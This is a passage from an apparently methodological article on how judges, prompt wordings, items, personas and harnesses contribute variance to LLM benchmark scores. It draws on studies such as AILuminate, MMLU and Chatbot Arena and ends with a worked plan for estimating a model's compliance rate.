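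The first application uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also paid Messing's salary for the work. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each answered 36 of its prompts. Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judges labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repeats.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
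|---|---:|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within hazard categories | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve judges account for 73% of the variance. When Messing left out one judge at a time, their share ranged from 68% to 83%. About 94% of responses were clearly safe, and the variance was concentrated in the borderline 6%, where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

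The study varied the wording of the judges' instructions, while the models' responses stayed fixed. The tiny share for wording therefore doesn't show that models respond in the same way to different wordings of a harmful request. Each item is a prompt paired with a response, so the variation between items mixes differences between requests with differences between the four models. The study has only three judges, so the 43.8% describes the spread among those three and is a poor guide to judges in general.

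Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs. The baseline was one judge and one wording for all 141 items. At the same cost, using fewer items and more judges reduced the standard error by 9%. Three judges with three wordings each reduced it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, gained only another 5%. Averaging over judges reduces the error from choosing one of them, but correcting a mistake they all make requires human labels or items with known answers.

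#### Multiple-choice questions

MMLU questions have an answer key, so they need no judge. Messing gave 200 questions to three models in four wordings, at three temperatures, with eight repeats. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, the interaction between question and model for 10.5%, and differences between subjects for 7.7%. All terms involving wording totalled 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

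Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were so long that they were cut off before the answer. Counting them as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variation from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding this wording was reasonable, because the wordings were supposed to keep the answer format constant, and a cut-off response doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. But the finding that wording hardly matters on MMLU then applies only to wordings that keep the format constant, and a developer who forgets the instruction will find that wording matters a great deal. Testers should therefore write down which wordings count as interchangeable before they see any scores.

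Messing also simulated three ways to allocate a fixed number of calls. The first used one wording and sent every question three times. The second used one wording and asked a new question with every call. The third followed the projections from a pilot of 30 questions, so it added questions until the remaining 170 ran out and then added wordings. Repeating every question produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as following the projections. The second strategy did well until it ran out of questions, and then its error stopped falling. At large budgets, its error was about twice that of the third strategy.

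The second comparison depends on the pool having only 200 questions. The full benchmark is far larger, so testers with a large budget could keep adding questions well past that number. The advice to add wordings matters most for small benchmarks, where testers can quickly run out of questions.

#### More data, worse coverage

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. Messing took 4,676 of these matches and had three judges score each match with five wordings of the instructions. The target was the average result over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. A conventional 95% interval from a single combination contained the target reasonably often with samples of 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Intervals that also accounted for the variance between judges and wordings contained the target at least 95% of the time.

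More matches make the conventional interval narrower, but they don't move its centre closer to the average over other judges and wordings. Likewise, in the running example, the naive 95% interval contains the true compliance rate 59% of the time with one repeat per combination, 30% with five repeats, and 10% with 50.

The wider intervals allow for new judges and wordings, so they are too wide for a claim about the fixed panel of 15 combinations. In simulations, they contained the true value for that panel 99% to 100% of the time. For such a claim, Messing recommends holding the panel fixed and bootstrapping over matches.

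Averaging also makes it harder to manipulate a leaderboard by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The best of 27 equally good versions will score about two standard deviations above their average by luck. With one judge and one wording, that advantage was 56 points on the leaderboard's Elo rating scale, and averaging over all 15 combinations reduced it to 32.

In agent tests, scores also vary with the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Messing reanalysed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and estimated that a model's score varies between harnesses with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, excluding harness effects common to all models. If the difference between two models under one harness is used to estimate their difference under other harnesses, the error therefore has a standard deviation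 of at least √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, while wider intervals that included other sources of variation separated none.

### Why the shares differ between studies

Published shares of variance for wordings or personas are hard to use in place of a pilot, partly because researchers calculate them from different totals. Messing reports shares of the variance of an average, which depend on how many judges, items and wordings the design includes. Other studies report shares of the variance of a single response. In the running example, the two calculations give very different shares.

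| Source | One response | Average of 5,000 | One response, after adding 100 severe requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request | 25% | 48% | 33% |
| Persona | 2.5% | 48% | 1.1% |
| Request × persona | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| Residual | 66% | 3% | 59% |

The last column assumes that the testers add 100 requests so severe that the model always refuses them, whatever the persona. Adding them reduces the personas' share of the variation by more than half, even though the model responds to the original 100 exactly as before for every persona.

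Where the variation lies also depends on the outcome being measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats of each. They scored each response for both originality and number of ideas.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
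|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeat | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the rest comes from the interaction between model and prompt. The ten prompts included small changes such as typing errors, but also an example answer, an instruction to reason in steps and a creative persona for the model to adopt. Plain paraphrases alone would probably account for a much smaller share. The study has no component for items because every prompt was about the same bottle, so it can't show how much results would vary across items.

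In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) studied the human answers that simulated respondents are meant to reproduce, using a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 54.8% of the remaining variance came from people's stable views on particular questions, 6.4% from a general tendency to answer higher or lower, and 38.8% from noise. A language model given a persona based on each person's earlier answers recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. Testers who average each persona's answers over all questions would therefore miss most of what distinguishes one person from another. However, the 54.8% describes people, and a model's own responses may contain much less interaction between persona and item, so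 testers can't use that figure to plan an evaluation of refusals.

Even when items account for a small share of the variance, measuring each one many times can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts changes a model's next verdict. The study measured 8,387 shifts from the verdict in a fresh conversation, across 12 models and 63 items. Items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in these shifts and models for 2.6%. The share for items is small partly because subtracting the fresh verdict removes each item's baseline. But each item had about 133 measurements, and after applying the design effect for items, Temkit found that the data were equivalent to about 870 independent measurements.

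That figure applies to claims about these 12 models. For claims about models in general, the smaller component matters more, because each model has about 700 measurements. The design effect is roughly 1 + 132 × 0.066 + 698 × 0.026 = 28, so the data carry about as much information as 300 independent measurements. On this calculation, the average shift of 5.4 points towards "no" has a standard error of about 1.8 points and remains significant. The shift is a good reason to start a new conversation for every response.

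Estimated shares are also very uncertain when a factor has few levels. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) analysed how far 16 language models' ratings of mathematics lesson transcripts departed from how much the pupils learned. The median estimate for the prompt's share of the variation was 2%, but the 95% interval ran from 0% to 58%. For the seven rating tasks, the estimate was 8% and the interval ran from 1% to 62%. The data therefore can't rule out that prompts matter more than any other factor, which readers would miss if they saw only the medians.

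Reliability coefficients also carry over poorly from one set of items to another. Żatuchin found a reliability of 0.96 at five repeats for the number of brands that models named across 250 different questions. For five versions of a single question about gifts, it was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The number of brands differs between questions but hardly differs between versions of one question, so the same amount of noise hides more of the difference between versions. An earlier version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but Żatuchin withdrew the recommendations after finding that the results behind them came from synthetic data. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the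 scored answers differed in quality.

### When more requests cannot help

Statistical power normally approaches 100% as the sample grows. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that this fails when an experiment has two random factors and only one of them is sampled in greater numbers. In their example, participants respond to targets (pictures or words), half of them in each condition. With few targets, power levels off below 100% no matter how many people take part.

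The variance between targets limits the power. For a standardised difference of 0.5 between the conditions, suppose targets account for 30% of the total variance. With eight targets, four in each condition, the estimated difference has a variance of 0.3/4 + 0.3/4 = 0.15 even with unlimited participants. The effect is therefore 1.3 standard errors, and the power can't exceed about 20%. With 32 targets, the limit is about 70%. If targets account for only 10% of the variance, the limits are about 46% for eight targets and 99% for 32.

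The number of user personas limits precision in the same way. Suppose testers write five female and five male personas to learn whether the model complies more readily with women than with men. The model's compliance varies across personas with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the difference between the two groups has a standard error of √(2 × 0.004/5), or 4 points, even with unlimited requests and repeats. If the true gap is 6 points, the testers have about a 26% chance of detecting it. With 20 personas of each gender, the chance rises to about 83%.

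A better design can help more than a larger one. Judd and colleagues recommend crossing a random factor with the condition whenever possible. The testers could write ten biographies, each in a female and a male version that differ only in gender. Differences between biographies then cancel, leaving only differences in the effect of gender. If that effect varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error with unlimited requests is 3/√10, or about 1 point. The testers will then almost always detect a gap of 6 points.

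Judges have a similar limit. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt setup. If one judge scores every answer, adding questions can't raise the reliability of the scores above

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

The second component measures how much judges disagree about which systems are better. Only adding judges can average it out, because it does not depend on the number of questions. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the limit was 0.60 for a panel that included weak and outdated judges and 0.80 for a panel of six current ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a single judge from the larger panel needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

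The limit also depends on the scoring method. When judges compared two answers instead of giving each a score from 0 to 5, the estimated limit rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. But the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers should therefore present every pair in both orders.

### Incomplete crossing

Complete crossing gets expensive as factors are added. With 500 requests and 100 personas, a single response per combination takes 50,000 calls. But the testers can send each request with only ten of the personas, chosen so that every persona appears equally often. This takes 5,000 calls, and the variance of the average is:

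0.04/500 + 0.004/100 + (0.01 + 0.106)/5,000 = 0.000143

The standard error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 for all 50,000 combinations and 2.9 for the original 5,000 responses. The numbers of requests and personas affect the standard error far more than whether every request is paired with every persona.

At the extreme, every response uses a new request and a new persona. No two responses share anything, so the naive formula is correct and gives a standard error of √(0.16/5,000), or 0.57 points. Judd and colleagues point out that such a nested design always has more power than a crossed one with the same number of responses per participant, but can require an unrealistic number of targets. Their compromise is to split the experiment into blocks, each with its own participants and targets. In the running example, ten blocks, each with 50 requests and ten personas, would also give a standard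 error of 1.2 points, and the testers could still compare personas on the same requests within a block.

Incomplete crossing makes comparisons between particular personas much less precise. If each request is paired with ten of the 100 personas, the nurse appears with only 50 requests, and the student appears with very few of the same ones. The estimated gap between nurse and student then has a standard error of about 7 points, even after a mixed model adjusts for the difficulty of the requests, compared with 2.5 points with complete crossing. Testers should therefore cross the levels they want to compare with every request, and sample only the factors they want to average over.

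Interactions also become harder to estimate without repeats, because testers can't separate the effect of a particular combination of request and persona from chance. This doesn't affect the average, since the formula divides the two components by the same number. But testers who want to know how much a persona's effect varies between requests need to repeat at least some combinations. If each request appears in only one wording, they also can't tell whether the request or the wording caused a refusal. With several factors, testers can usually estimate interactions between two factors, but they can't separate interactions among three or more from chance.

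The false-refusal study drew ten variations of each text at random. Random subsets are simple to draw, but they can be uneven. If the nurse persona gets 50 random requests, their average difficulty has a standard deviation of 20/√50, or 2.8 points. Balanced subsets, which give each persona a similar mix of mild and severe requests, avoid most of this variation.

Testers can also vary the wording without sending more prompts, by using a different format for each repeat. In the earlier calculation, because the evaluation stated the persona in only one format, a standard deviation of 5 points between formats doubled the standard error to 5.8 points. Using a different format for each of the five repeats reduces the format variance from 0.0025 to 0.0005 and the standard error to 3.6 points, still with 5,000 responses.

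### A worked plan

Suppose the testers now want a new estimate of the compliance rate, with a 95% interval that extends no more than 4 percentage points to either side. They have a budget of 5,000 responses.

1. Define the estimand. The testers write: "The average compliance rate of this model version at temperature 1, with borderline requests like those in last month's logs, under user personas drawn from our list of occupations. Every request and every persona has equal weight." Requests and personas are therefore random, and the model and temperature are fixed.

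2. Check the software. In Anand's study, a gateway initially returned saved copies for 99.8% of repeated inputs, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The testers send 20 inputs several times and confirm that each response has a new identifier.

3. Run a pilot. They send 40 requests with each of 20 personas twice, for 1,600 responses. Three judges and two people label a random 300 of these, to show whether the choice of judge matters.

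4. Estimate the components. Suppose the estimates match the running example, with standard deviations of 20 points between requests and 6 between personas. Given the size of the pilot, the true values could be anywhere from about 16 to 26 points and from 4 to 10 points. The testers project the error for the upper values as well as for the estimates.

5. Allocate the budget. They choose 320 new requests and 80 new personas. Each request meets ten personas once, and each persona meets 40 requests, for 3,200 responses. They also write 20 formats for stating the persona and use each one equally often, mixed evenly across requests and personas. If formats vary by 5 points, the variance is:

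   0.04/320 + 0.004/80 + 0.0025/20 + 0.116/3,200 = 0.000336

The standard error is 1.8 points. With only 20 formats, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.09, so the interval extends 3.8 points to either side. With the upper values for requests and personas, it would extend about 4.7 points. The testers accept this risk because removing it would take many more prompts.

6. Deal with the judges. If the three judges' compliance rates differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, relying on one of them adds 0.0009 to the variance, more than all the other sources together. The standard error would then be 3.5 points. Averaging three judges would reduce it to 2.5. The testers first compare the judges with the human labels, because a judge that is consistently too lenient needs new instructions or a replacement.

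7. Register the analysis before the main run. The document contains the estimand, the projected error and the rules for excluding a format or a cut-off response. People who haven't seen any compliance rates decide whether the formats are interchangeable. The document also names the judges and gives the formula:

```
lmer(comply ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | persona) + (1 | format), data = responses)
```

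The analysis has no term for combinations of request and persona, because each combination occurs only once. The testers will report the average in percentage points, the 95% interval and the standard deviation of every random effect. If the software estimates a variance component as zero, they will also report the interval calculated with the pilot's value for that component.

The same arrangement also works for a comparison of two system prompts. The testers send all 3,200 combinations under both prompts, which takes 6,400 responses. If the new prompt's effect varies by 15 points between requests and by 5 between personas, as in the earlier example, the standard error of its average effect is:

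√(0.0225/320 + 0.0025/80 + 2 × 0.114/3,200) = 1.3 points

The original table of 100 requests and ten personas gave 2.3 points from 10,000 responses. This calculation assumes that the prompt's effect is the same in every format. The analysis also needs random slopes for requests and personas. The pilot should include both prompts, because a pilot with only the old prompt cannot show how much the new prompt's effect varies.
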